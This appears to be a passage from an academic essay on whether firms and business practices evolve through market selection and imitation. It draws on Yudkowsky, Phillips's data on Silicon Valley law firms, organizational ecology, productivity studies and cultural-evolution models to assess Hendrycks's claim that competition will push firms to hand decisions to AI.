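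Penrose also worried that the analogy gives the growth of firms an "aura" of naturalness "and even inevitability", which draws attention away from ethics and public policy. Levallois reports that she became less critical later in life and told Hodgson that she had revised her opinion. Her warning still applies to predictions that competition will force firms to hand their decisions to AI, because managers and legislators make choices along the way.

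### Yudkowsky's limit of a few generations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, grants in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that corporations compete, sometimes die and occasionally produce spin-offs. He argues that this is not enough, because spin-offs resemble their parents too little. Much of a corporation's character comes from its leading executives, and chief executives "cannot divide themselves by fission". (A firm could copy an AI manager, so this limit would not apply to one.) He concludes that if great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble their great-great-grandparents, selection can accumulate over no more than about four generations.

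He contrasts this with DNA, which copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage can take 768 generations to spread, and it lasts long enough for a second gene that depends on it to arise. He estimates that even if corporations copied themselves perfectly, they would have had at most ten generations so far.

On this view, bankruptcy only sorts firms. Yudkowsky compares it with the night sky, where long-lived stars are easier to see than stars that exploded early, although no star passes on its longevity to others. He credits human designers with most of a corporation's complexity. A design may take a thousand bits of information to specify, he argues, while whether the firm went bankrupt adds only a handful more. If bankruptcy removes half of all firms, for example, survival supplies at most one bit, enough to answer a single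 yes-or-no question about what works. These estimates give a rough scale to Penrose's point.

The claim about four generations holds only if spin-offs fall back towards a fixed baseline. Suppose they keep 30 per cent of whatever made their parents unusual. Less than 1 per cent of an ancestor's difference then remains after four generations. If S is again the amount by which successful parents exceed the average, four generations of selection bring the industry to 0.425S above that fixed baseline, which is almost its ceiling.

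If spin-offs revert to the industry's current average, the gain after four generations is 1.2S and still growing. A firm's distant descendants also look little like it in this case. Its advantage has blurred, as Yudkowsky says, but it has helped raise the industry's average. Managers who try things supply the new variation needed for further gains. Weak resemblance alone therefore does not establish Yudkowsky's conclusion. He would also need to show that something holds firms to a fixed standard.

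A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay points out that selection can have large effects without producing anything complex. If one self-copying machine in a large population loses the circuit that stops it from copying, a single round of selection may be enough to cause a disaster.

### What Silicon Valley's law firms inherited

Finding out whether spin-offs resemble their parents takes data. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, used annual legal directories to follow the law firms of Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. The area had six partnerships at the start and 209 at the end, and 513 existed at some point. Phillips counted a firm as offspring if any founder had worked at another Silicon Valley firm in the previous three years, and 137 firms, or 27 per cent, had a local parent in this sense. He counted a firm as failed when it disappeared from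 the directory or shrank to one lawyer.

The directories do not record routines, so Phillips used each founder's former rank as a measure of how much the founder could take to the new firm. Associates are salaried juniors, partners own the firm together, and name partners are the partners whose names appear in the firm's name. A name partner helps set the firm's strategy and deals with its most important clients.

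Founders who had been name partners set up firms more like the ones they had left than founders from lower ranks did. Their firms shared more areas of practice with the old firm and had a more similar ratio of associates to partners. Among the lower ranks, former partners and former associates did not differ in this respect. The ratio of associates to partners is basic to how a law firm makes money, so the resemblance extends beyond the choice of clients.

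Having a parent also predicted survival. Phillips's estimates imply the following failure rates, after adjustment for such things as firm size, the founders' ages and the number of competitors:

| Comparison | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|
| All founders from local firms, against none | 0.72 |
| Offspring in their first six years, against new firms with no local parent | 0.62 |
| Founder a former name partner, against a former associate | 0.44 |
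| Parent recently failed, against parent still open | 2.3 |
| More than one parent, against one | 2.4 |

The last figure is based on only 19 firms with more than one parent and could be due to chance. The effect of a failed parent is better supported, although it falls to about 2 when the model also includes the parent's size and age. This effect comes close to meeting the condition as Lewontin worded it in 1970, since the offspring of less successful firms were themselves less successful.

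### Inheritance, or talented founders with clients?

These results could arise because founders bring routines, because they bring clients and contacts, or because they are good lawyers who would have succeeded anyway. Only the transfer of routines is inheritance of the kind Nelson and Winter had in mind. Firms promote lawyers who are good at attracting work, so former name partners have already been selected for that ability. Phillips adjusted for the founders' ages, and offspring firms did not have older founders than other firms, but age is a poor measure of talent. He also had no reliable data on which clients moved.

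The parents' failure rates suggest that clients and staff mattered. Just after someone left to start a new firm, the parent's failure rate rose more than fourfold, even adjusting for departures in general. If the new firm worked in more than half of the parent's areas of law, the parent's failure rate was about seven times what it would otherwise have been. The parent loses a client who follows a partner to the new firm, though it keeps any routine the new firm copies. To that extent, founding a law firm is less like reproduction than like dividing up the parent's assets.

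The reverse explanation is that lawyers leave because a firm is already failing. Phillips calculated each firm's risk of failure and tested whether firms at higher risk produced more offspring. He estimated that they did, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. He reads this as a lack of evidence for the reverse explanation, which is fair, but the test was too weak to rule it out.

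Other results are hard to explain by clients alone. Firms with several parents were estimated to do worse than firms with one, though they should have done better if founders brought only resources. Phillips suggests that founders from different firms have to reconcile different ways of working. Coming from a large firm helped lower-ranked founders but not former name partners. He attributes this to the elaborate procedures that senior lawyers bring from large firms, which do not suit a small one. He concludes that founders may pass on routines whether or not they are useful, as parents pass on harmful genes along with helpful ones.

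The advantage of having a parent was clear only in the first six years. This timing does not show whether the advantage came from a stock of clients or from inherited routines. The advantage from clients would fade over time, but so would the advantage from routines if competitors learned equally good ones or if the weakest of the other firms had already closed.

The law firms therefore provide reasonable evidence that offspring resemble their parents across one generation, and weaker evidence that routines cause the resemblance. Phillips warns against generalizing. A law firm's main assets are its people and their relationships, and people can leave and take those relationships with them. Silicon Valley's legal market also grew for most of the period. He expects a founder's previous employer to matter less in an industry where expensive machinery determines how people work.

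### Too few offspring

The same data also show that firms have few offspring, a problem Yudkowsky did not emphasize. The 513 firms had 137 offspring, or about 0.27 each. At that rate, 200 firms would have about one great-great-grandchild between them. The true rate is higher, because firms that opened shortly before 1996 had little time to reproduce and because Phillips's definition misses founders who left a local firm more than three years earlier. Even if the rate were twice as high, there would be only one great-great-grandchild for every twelve firms. Most lines would therefore end before four generations of low-fidelity copying could erase what they inherited.

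The population grew anyway because most new firms had no local parent. Some were branches of firms elsewhere, and others had founders who had not recently worked at a Silicon Valley firm, although they may have practised in another city. Whether the baseline is fixed or moving depends on where such founders get their methods. Phillips notes that in some industries technology, or the need to look legitimate to outsiders, may shape a new firm's routines more than its founders do. The law-firm data cover only parents and their immediate offspring, so they cannot show whether the baseline was fixed or moving.

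### Franchises and branches

Copying is much more accurate when a company reproduces its own outlets. A franchisor licenses local owners to run copies of a business and gives them the same manual, equipment and training. The parent is known, its offspring are easy to count, and a successful chain can have many of them. A chain of ten restaurants that grows by 20% a year will have about sixty after a decade.

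Close copying also removes the variation that selection needs. Yudkowsky makes this point about hypothetical self-copying machines. If each machine receives an exact copy of the original instructions, an error in assembling one of them is not passed on. Similarly, a manager's improvement to a recipe is not passed on if the next restaurant gets its recipes from headquarters. The outlet is then rather like a liver cell, which may function well without affecting what the animal's offspring inherit. Improvements accumulate only if headquarters notices them and revises the manual. The chain can still compete with other chains, each with its own manual, but there are far fewer chains than restaurants.

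Even a close copy of a firm may not survive in a new market. Phillips's data include branch offices of law firms based in other cities, which could draw on an established firm's methods and money. In his simplest model, these branches failed at a rate nearly 50 per cent higher than otherwise similar firms. When he added further controls, the difference held up for branches of San Francisco firms but was less certain for the others. Phillips argues that branches failed more often because they lacked local contacts and knowledge. It may also be easier for a head office to close a branch than for partners to dissolve their only firm.

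### Which unit fits best

The firm has the strongest claim to be the interactor, because it makes profits, grows and goes bankrupt as a whole. About 8 per cent of Phillips's law firms failed each year, so firms can differ considerably in success. Inheritance is the condition that firms meet least well as units of selection in their own right, because most firms have no offspring and most new firms have no identifiable parent.

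A business unit or outlet can have many offspring that closely resemble it. It is weaker on variation, because differences that arise among outlets rarely reach new ones unless managers carry them over. Managers also decide which outlets to copy, so an outlet's success affects whether it is copied only through their judgement of it.

The routine fits Lewontin's conditions best. It can have many copies at once, both inside an expanding firm and among its imitators, and it can be copied without the firm reproducing. The case for routines is weaker on copying accuracy, which researchers have rarely measured directly. A lawyer who moves to a new firm may also take personal habits rather than the routine itself, and the new partners then have to rebuild the routine from those habits. Hodgson and Knudsen's scheme allows for this by treating habits as replicators too, but a practice can then change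 form each time it moves.

Hendrycks's prediction is more plausible if it concerns routines. A practice such as letting software approve loans without human review could spread through an industry if the lenders that use it expand, even if none of them has a spin-off. This spread would require only sorting, so Yudkowsky's limit on accumulation would not prevent it. The practice would still have to give those lenders a real advantage, and competition would have to be strong enough to turn it into growth.

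## Does competition remove the less fit firms?

Economists have disagreed since 1950 about how reliably competition makes efficient firms grow and inefficient ones shrink or close. Managers have some freedom to turn down a profitable technology if inefficient firms can last for decades, but no real choice if competition soon removes every firm with higher costs than its rivals.

### Success without intention

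Economists usually assume that firms choose whatever maximizes their profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that nobody can follow this rule when the future is uncertain. If one plan offers a higher average return and another a smaller risk of disaster, neither plan "maximizes profit". He proposed starting from results instead, since firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended.

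In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road. They were lucky, though an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic pattern changes too, although no traveller has changed course.

Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than other firms and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour even though no firm decided to. This is a variational change, in Levins and Lewontin's sense.

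He also warned against inferring skill from survival, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss a fair coin once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players have won equally often. About a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years and, if the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen after a thousand years. The number still playing is inversely proportional to the square root of time, so about 29 per cent of the pairs that last one year stop during the second, but only 5 per cent of those that last ten years stop during the eleventh. Older games are less likely to end because one player has usually built up a large lead by chance.

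Milton Friedman (1953) argued more boldly that a business gains the means to expand if it happens to act as a well-informed profit maximizer would, while other businesses lose resources unless outsiders supply more. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley 2002) identifies him with the view that profit-maximizing firms drive out all others. Friedman concluded that economists may assume that firms maximize profits, even if managers deny doing so. He thought that asking businessmen about their decisions was of little use, and compared it to asking octogenarians why they had lived so long.

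Alchian claimed only that surviving firms are better than their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. If no firm in an industry has found the best method, competition cannot select it.

### What market selection requires

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim with simple models of an industry in a dissertation he finished in 1964. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that Friedman's conclusion depended on assumptions he had not mentioned, including that firms' behaviour persists and that their growth depends on their profits.

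Alchian's example depends on each traveller keeping to one road. If they picked a new road at random every morning, those who found petrol today would be no more likely than the others to find it tomorrow, and the survivors would never concentrate on the right road. For a firm, which has no offspring, this persistence takes the place of heredity. Nelson and Winter later explained it by firms' routines.

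Selection favours a profitable method only if the profit makes the firm that uses it grow. In Blume and Easley's model, firms can pay for production only from retained earnings. Profit-maximizing firms then drive out the others, provided that their owners are equally patient. If they are not, a firm with a more patient owner can outgrow a more profitable one. Suppose that one owner earns 12 per cent a year and reinvests 90 per cent of the revenue, while a rival earns 8 per cent and reinvests 95 per cent. The first firm grows by 0.8 per cent a year (0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008) and the second by 2.6 per cent (0.95 × 1.08 = 1.026), so the less profitable firm eventually displaces the other.

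Uncertainty creates a similar problem. *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2007), describes a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner. A firm that maximizes the expected value of its owners' dividends never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. The policy that gives a firm the best chance of surviving is more cautious and pays its owners less.

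Prices can also change which firm is fittest. As a firm grows, it sells more of its product and buys more of its materials, and the resulting price changes may make a different technology more profitable. In some of Blume and Easley's examples, the industry cycles and never settles. In their survey, they add that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

Friedman's exception for outside resources is important. Investors with mistaken beliefs may support a badly run firm, and Blume and Easley show that these investors need not run out of money. When people cannot trade on every possible outcome, over-optimistic investors may bid up asset prices so far that better-informed people choose to spend their money now. The optimists save more, and their share of the wealth grows.

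A firm can even improve its chances of survival by giving up profit. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, points out that a firm with market power may gain by harming its rivals more than itself. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product, and its price is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If each sells 4 units, the price is 4, each earns 16, and neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If one sells 5 units instead, the price falls to 3, and that firm earns 15 while its rival earns 12. The firm that expanded now earns less than before but more than its rival, which improves its chances if survival depends on relative profits.

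### Why inert organizations may survive

These models assume persistence, and sociologists have offered a theory of where it comes from. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Hannan and Freeman argued that strong pressures keep organizations from changing their structure, and proposed to explain change by competition and selection within populations of organizations. This approach became organizational ecology. Singh and Lumsden summarize its main principle in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (1990): the mix of organizations changes mainly because some open and others close.

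The units in this theory are organizational forms, such as the specialist and the generalist restaurant. A specialist does well while demand suits it, and a generalist can cope with more kinds of demand. Most writers on organizations expected generalists to do better whenever demand was highly variable. Hannan and Freeman predicted that the length of the swings would matter too. A specialist can survive short swings, however large, so generalists should have the advantage only when swings are both large and long. Their restaurant data fit this prediction, though Singh and Lumsden thought too few other studies had tested it.

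In 1984, Hannan and Freeman argued that organizations resist change as a by-product of what makes them successful. Customers, lenders and courts prefer organizations that deliver the same quality every time and can account for what they did. To do this, an organization must reproduce its structure from day to day, with the same roles, procedures and chains of approval, and a structure that reproduces itself well is hard to change. Selection therefore favours reliable organizations, which tend to be inert. This structural inertia increases with age as staff learn their roles and outsiders come to trust the organization.

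Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, restated part of this argument as a formal theorem. According to the theorem, median inertia rises over time in a population that no new organizations join. The effect is stronger in intricate organizations, where one change forces many others, and in opaque ones, where managers cannot see in advance what a change will involve. The theorem shows what would happen if its premises held, but it is not evidence that they do.

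The theory predicts that new organizations will fail more often than old ones, and Singh and Lumsden found in their review that most studies supported this prediction. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the average death rate also falls if the frailest organizations close first, even if none becomes more reliable with age. The Parisian coin-tossers show the same decline through luck alone. In one of the studies they cite, the effect remained after statistical adjustment for unobserved differences between organizations, but other populations showed different patterns.

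Founding and death rates also depend on how many organizations of the same kind already exist. While a kind is rare, each new organization makes it more familiar to banks, customers and officials, so foundings rise and deaths fall. Once the kind is common, competition for customers and staff reverses both trends. An unfamiliar kind of company may therefore struggle at first even if it is efficient.

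Competition can favor more than one form of organization in the same market. The organizational ecologist Glenn Carroll studied markets in which large producers have lower costs. When a few of them dominate the middle of such a market, they leave customers with less common tastes to others, and the specialists who serve those customers survive better than before.

### Replacement or adaptation?

How a better method spreads through an industry depends on the inertia of its firms. If firms cannot alter their core methods, it spreads only when firms that use it replace those that don't (the selection term of the Price equation). It spreads mostly by adaptation (the transmission term) if managers can adopt it whenever they like, and both processes may operate at once. Writers on organizations often reserve the word "Darwinian" for the view that firms adapt poorly, but Hodgson considers this label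 misleading in *Understanding Organizational Evolution*.

The speed of a change helps to show whether it spread by adoption or by the removal of firms. Suppose that only new firms use a new method, and that 8 per cent of established firms close each year, as in Phillips's data on law firms. After about eight years, half of the established firms will still be open and using the old method. Software that most firms in an industry are using two years after its release must therefore have spread by adoption, since hardly any firms had time to fail for lack of it. Their managers may have feared being driven out, but that fear is a different cause from the removal of firms, and it may be mistaken.

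Inertia also bears on Hendrycks's scenario, in which a firm first drops its checks on AI systems and then gives them control of budgets and staff. According to Hannan and Freeman's theory, reorganizing a firm's core is dangerous in itself because it destroys routines and relationships that made the firm reliable. A firm that cannot explain its decisions to a court or an insurer also loses accountability. These losses may be smaller for a new firm that builds its procedures around AI from the start.

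### How strong is selection in practice?

Producers in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which they would not do if competition removed the inefficient ones quickly. The economist Chad Syverson reports in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) that within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the ratio is more than five to one. Part of the gap reflects errors in the data and differences in price and quality, since researchers often measure output by its sales value. But the gap is far too large to fit the idea that only the most productive survive.

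Stronger competition narrows the productivity gap between firms. In *Market Structure and Productivity* (2004), Syverson compared local markets for ready-mixed concrete. Concrete is expensive to transport, so plants compete mainly with their neighbours. Where customers were densely packed and could easily switch suppliers, the average plant was more productive and fewer plants were very unproductive.

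Productivity is also fairly persistent, as Winter's argument requires. Syverson puts the correlation between a plant's relative productivity in one year and the next at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, a plant loses about half of its lead in two years, so the lead won't have much effect unless the plant's growth responds quickly.

Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan measured how much of an industry's progress comes from replacement, in *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001). They divided the growth of productivity in American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987 into four parts, which correspond closely to the terms of the Price equation:

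| Source of growth | Share of total | Term of the Price equation |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving plants improved | 48% | Transmission |
| Surviving plants that improved also gained market share | 34% | Transmission, with growing plants counting for more |
| Surviving plants that were already productive gained market share | −8% | Selection |
| New plants replaced plants that closed | 26% | Selection for the closures; the new plants have no recorded parents |

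Replacement of closed plants accounted for about a quarter of the productivity growth. Among the survivors, plants that were more productive at the start of the decade lost a little of their share of output on average. A second formula, less sensitive to measurement error, shows them gaining share slightly, but the contribution of replacement is about the same. On either formula, most of the growth came from plants that changed, so manufacturers were less inert than the simplest version of organizational ecology suggests.

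The same researchers found a very different pattern in shops. *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s* (2006) attributes virtually all the growth in retail labour productivity to new establishments that displaced much less productive ones. Many of the new shops belonged to national chains, and many that closed were independent. A shopkeeper can hardly copy a national chain's warehouses and purchasing system, so the better method spread when customers switched shops.

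Growth among surviving firms follows efficiency only loosely in Europe too. *Corporate Performances and Market Selection* (2010), by Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi, Nadia Jacoby and colleagues, found that more productive Italian and French manufacturers were more profitable, but that neither productivity nor profitability had much connection with growth. *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (2015), by Dosi and other colleagues, covered France, Germany, Britain and the United States. It found that changes in a firm's productivity accounted for some 15 to 20 per cent of the variation in growth rates, and that its relative level of productivity mattered much less. That share may overstate selection, because growth can itself raise measured productivity, as when a firm fills more orders with the same staff.

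If productivity is only loosely connected to growth, more productive firms may gain little in size. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that productivity explains 4 per cent of the variation in firms' growth (a correlation of 0.2) and that growth rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A firm one standard deviation above average in productivity then grows 4 points a year faster than the average firm. If it keeps 70 per cent of its productivity lead each year, its extra growth is 4 points in the first year, 2.8 in the second, about 2 in the third, and so on, adding up to about 13. Although the firm started well ahead of most of its industry, it ends up only about 13 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

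Company deaths are common but hard to interpret. In *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp, Marcus Hamilton, Geoffrey West and Luís Bettencourt followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. In every sector, half of the companies listed at any given time disappeared within about ten years, and a company's risk of disappearing did not depend on how long it had been listed. At that rate, about one company in a thousand would last a century.

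If listed companies differed greatly and permanently in their ability to survive, the weak ones would disappear first, and the risk of disappearing would fall over time among the rest. A constant risk suggests that such differences are small or short-lived, or that something like ageing offsets them. Many of the "deaths" were mergers and takeovers, which happen to successful companies as well as failing ones. When a rival buys a company for its technology, the company leaves the stock exchange, but the technology may spread further.

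These findings are compatible because closure and growth depend on different things. A firm closes when it can no longer pay its bills, which is most likely if it is very inefficient, so closures remove some of the worst producers. Growth requires customers, finance and managers who want to expand, and an efficient family firm may not want to open a second factory. Subsidies keep some weak firms open, and market power lets others charge enough to cover high costs. Luck also matters, since an unexpected contract can save a badly run firm and a customer's bankruptcy can ruin a good one.

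### Does competition leave firms no choice?

A manager who says that competition forces the firm to use AI is claiming that AI gives rivals a bigger advantage than the firm can withstand. Where one plant can survive beside another that is nearly twice as productive, not every firm needs a technology that cuts costs by 5 per cent to survive. A firm may need it if it barely breaks even, or if its customers can easily switch suppliers, as concrete buyers can in a dense city. Whether AI gives its users such an advantage is a separate question.

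Retail is the better precedent for Hendrycks's argument. Most independent shopkeepers could lose their customers without making a wrong decision about technology, because the competition came from new branches of firms that were organized differently. If companies designed around AI had a comparable advantage, they could displace companies run by people even if every existing manager declined to change. American retailing took about a decade to change on this scale. A similar pace would give governments and customers time to respond, but software companies may be able to expand faster than companies that have to build shops.

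Competition also acts on all of a firm's costs and revenues together. A bank can keep human loan officers after its rivals have dropped them if it has cheaper funding or more loyal depositors. Over many firms and years, selection may still reduce the share of banks with loan officers, but that does not determine what any particular bank must do.

A firm's survival depends on being better than its actual competitors, so the pressure on it depends partly on what those competitors are allowed to do. If a law requires every lender in a country to have a person review loan refusals, no lender there loses business to a domestic rival by complying. The law raises these lenders' costs and may help foreign lenders that can serve the same borrowers from abroad. Where foreign lenders cannot do so, no lender can gain an advantage by dropping human review, and lenders continue to compete on price and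 service.

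## Can practices evolve when they are imitated rather than inherited?

A manager can copy a rival's method within months, without either firm closing or founding another. Copying may explain some of the productivity that American manufacturing gained from changes within plants that stayed open. Practices such as pricing rules and hiring procedures might evolve even though firms have few offspring, if imitation can substitute for inheritance. Hendrycks assumes that it can, but some anthropologists doubt it because they think people who imitate a practice mostly rebuild it from what they already know.

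### Learning from many parents

According to dual-inheritance theory, people inherit genes from their parents and culture from anyone they learn from. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed the theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) by adapting the mathematics of population genetics. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) describes the routes that such models allow. Transmission is vertical when people learn from their parents, oblique when they learn from unrelated members of their parents' generation, and horizontal when they learn from their peers. A law firm gets its methods vertically if it keeps those of its founder's old firm, and horizontally if it copies a competitor of its own age. Because firms of all ages operate side by side, oblique copying is hard to distinguish from horizontal copying.

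Boyd and Richerson also modelled how learners alter what they learn and how they choose what to copy. For example, the manager of a clinic who has to decide how to remind patients of their appointments might do any of the following:

| Process | What the manager does |
|---|---|
| Guided variation | Takes over the previous manager's reminder letters, sees that patients ignore them, and changes to text messages |
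| Content bias | Compares the letters, phone calls and text messages that other clinics use, and picks the cheapest |
| Success bias | Copies the clinic with the fewest missed appointments |
| Prestige bias | Copies a famous teaching hospital without checking how many of its patients turn up |
| Conformist bias | Uses text messages because most clinics do |

Guided variation changes the practice itself, so it belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. The biases change how often managers copy each existing practice, so Acerbi and Mesoudi treat them as forms of selection. A bias has no effect unless practices vary. If every clinic sends letters, a manager can't discover text messages by comparing clinics, but can still invent them.

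Copying a successful organization can spread practices that contributed nothing to its success. In an experiment that Acerbi and Mesoudi describe, adults watched someone get a reward out of a box by a series of actions, some of them useless. When the experimenter demonstrated, most adults copied the useless actions too, even if the box was transparent and they could see that these did nothing. When another participant demonstrated, they copied the useless actions only if the box was opaque. A manager who studies a successful rival from outside is usually in the same position as the adults with the opaque box, unable to see which actions matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* notes that when people learn from others besides their parents, a trait can spread even though it lowers the fitness of those who adopt it.

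### Copied units or rebuilt ideas?

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins introduced the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation, such as a tune or a fashion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett adopted the idea in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). On their view, memes are replicators, so a meme can become common because people readily copy it, whether or not it benefits them.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber replied that people seldom copy ideas. They see or hear what others do, infer what lies behind it, and build their own version. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a student taking notes in a lecture. If the lecturer misspells a word, the student will usually write it correctly because she already knows the word.

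When people's reconstructions converge on a version, Sperber calls that version an attractor. Some attractors come from human psychology. Children who hear the word "red" applied to various shades settle on much the same typical red because their colour vision is alike. Other attractors come from people's surroundings. Two firms may end up with similar fire-evacuation plans because their buildings have similar exits, even if one manager copied the other's plan carelessly.

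An attractor is a fixed baseline, so it limits how far selection can move a practice. Sperber concluded that selection usually matters little in culture, since ideas change too much as they pass between minds. Gil-White, in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, thinks both sides are wrong to test for replicators, because selection can build adaptations without them.

Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, accept that Sperber may be right about how people learn many things, but deny that his conclusion follows. One of their models has two attractors, which they illustrate with sharecropping contracts in Illinois. In some communities landowners and farmers split the crop equally, and in others the landowner takes two-thirds. Hardly anyone uses any other split, perhaps because simple ratios are easier to remember. Suppose that anyone who comes across another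 split remembers it as the nearer of these two. The population soon consists of two types, and even a weak tendency to copy people who use one contract rather than the other then decides which contract takes over.

Nicolas Claidière and Sperber objected that in this model the contract people prefer to copy coincides exactly with an attractor. If farmers with a ratio of 1.4 to 1 did best, learners would still round it to one of the simple ratios. They added that real attraction is probabilistic, so people sometimes escape it, and the outcome then depends on the relative strength of attraction and selection. Even on Henrich and Boyd's assumptions, selection in this model only determines which of two contracts that people find easy to think of will spread, and it cannot produce a third.

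### How unreliable learners can preserve a practice

Henrich and Boyd's best-known result, on the accuracy of imitation, comes from a model in which each person holds one of two beliefs, A or B. Newcomers infer other people's beliefs from their behaviour and are wrong 20 per cent of the time. Henrich and Boyd put this error rate at five orders of magnitude above the rate of genetic mutation.

If each newcomer learns from one person, the population's starting mix soon has little effect on its later mix. When a share q of the population holds A, the next share is 0.6q + 0.2, so any difference from an even split shrinks by 40% each round.

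Now suppose that each newcomer observes ten people and adopts the belief that seems most common among them. If everyone holds A, a newcomer will on average read eight of the ten correctly, which is still a clear majority for A. She adopts B only if she misreads at least six people, or misreads five and breaks the tie the wrong way. This happens about 2 per cent of the time, so a 20 per cent error rate for single inferences becomes a 2 per cent error rate for the population.

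In general, with error rate u, the chance that any one person appears to hold A is

p = q(1 − u) + (1 − q)u

and the next share of A is the chance that most of the people observed appear to hold it. The two rules have very different results in a population that starts with 80 per cent holding A:

| Round | Newcomers copy one person | Newcomers copy the majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% |
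| 1 | 68% | 87% |
| 2 | 61% | 93% |
| 5 | 52% | 97% |

Under the majority rule, the share levels off at about 97 per cent. A neighbouring population that starts with 80 per cent holding B levels off at about 97 per cent holding B, so the two stay different indefinitely. Each population keeps its tradition even though no newcomer has copied anyone accurately.

The rule favours whichever practice is already common, so a better practice has trouble getting started. Henrich and Boyd therefore add a success bias, in which newcomers observe people in proportion to their success. With the numbers above, if people with A are twice as successful as people with B, that is just enough for A to spread from a handful of people despite the errors. If they are only one and a half times as successful, A dwindles unless about a fifth of the population already holds it. Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that this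 works only if selection is strong, but they expect selection on culture to be strong, since innovations spread over decades.

The model also depends on newcomers making independent mistakes. If every visitor to a factory misunderstands the same step because it happens behind a closed door, observing ten factories won't correct the mistake. The rule also doesn't help a founder who has seen only one firm from the inside. Henrich and Boyd's evidence for conformity comes from psychological experiments and studies of how innovations spread, and managers may not weigh up ten firms in this way. The result shows that inaccurate copying does not rule out a lasting tradition, but not that industries have such traditions.

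Another of their models shows how a skill could improve when nobody makes an exact copy. Everyone tries to imitate the most skilled of N people. The most likely result falls short of that person's skill by an amount α, but results vary, with a spread of β, so a few learners surpass the expert by luck or by a fortunate mistake. The average skill then changes in each round by

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

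The group improves if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), where α is the typical shortfall and β is the spread. The group needs about 84 learners when the shortfall is five times the spread, and about 616 when it is seven times. Variation in learners' mistakes helps because it gives the next round a better expert to copy. But the formula assumes that the shortfall stays the same however skilled the expert becomes. If learners fall back towards a fixed attractor, the shortfall grows as the expert moves away from it, and improvement eventually stops.

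### Selection as one kind of cultural change

Claidière and colleagues propose a broader framework that covers both copying and reconstruction. For every pair of types in a population, they ask how many new items of one type each item of the other brings about in the next period. They write these numbers in a grid, with each type's effect on its own numbers along the diagonal. If nearly all the effects lie on the diagonal, items bring about more of their own kind, and the type with the highest number on the diagonal becomes the most common. This is natural selection, which they regard as a special case of attraction.

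They illustrate the general case with the word "data", which English speakers first pronounced in the Latin way, as "dar-ta". In their invented numbers, each use of either pronunciation leads to five new uses of the same one. Each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", which fits English speech better, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". "Day-ta" rises from almost nothing to 86 per cent of all uses and stays there. Each "dar-ta" has more descendants in total, 9 against 5.1, but "dar-ta" still loses ground because nearly half of its descendants are uses of "day-ta".

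Organizations affect one another in this way too. If a court fines a company for informal hiring, other companies may write formal hiring procedures. Formal procedures then become more common, even though an example of informal hiring prompted them.

Acerbi and Mesoudi object that if "attraction" includes selection, it covers every kind of directional cultural change, which "cultural evolution" already describes well. They prefer to use "attraction" only for changes that people make to a practice while passing it on, not for choices between practices that stay the same. The narrower meaning is more useful for judging Hendrycks's argument, because attraction towards what managers already find natural may produce different practices from selection for whatever spreads.

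They also argue that some practices are copied more accurately than others. Tying a Windsor knot requires getting every step right, because nine correct steps out of ten produce a tangle that doesn't show what went wrong. People therefore copy such procedures closely. They change a procedure more freely when they understand how it works, as when an experienced cook adapts a recipe to taste from the start. Written instructions with exact quantities, such as those in a franchisor's manual, make copying more accurate.

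### How to tell selection from attraction

A steady trend cannot show which process produced it. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over twenty generations, with each learner taking five singers as teachers. In all three versions of the simulation, songs became simpler at almost the same rate:

- Learners preferred teachers with simple songs, and on average sang as simply as their teachers did. Selection caused the whole change.
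- Learners picked their teachers at random, but forgot the odder passages and filled in something more obvious. There was no selection.
- Learners preferred teachers with complicated songs, but simplified what they learned even more. Selection worked against the trend.

The same ambiguity arises when the forms used in an industry get shorter every year. Clerks may be copying the shortest forms, or each clerk may be leaving something out. To tell which, a researcher needs to know who copied from whom and to compare each copy with its source. The choice of sources gives the selection term of the Price equation, and the differences between copies and sources give the transmission term.

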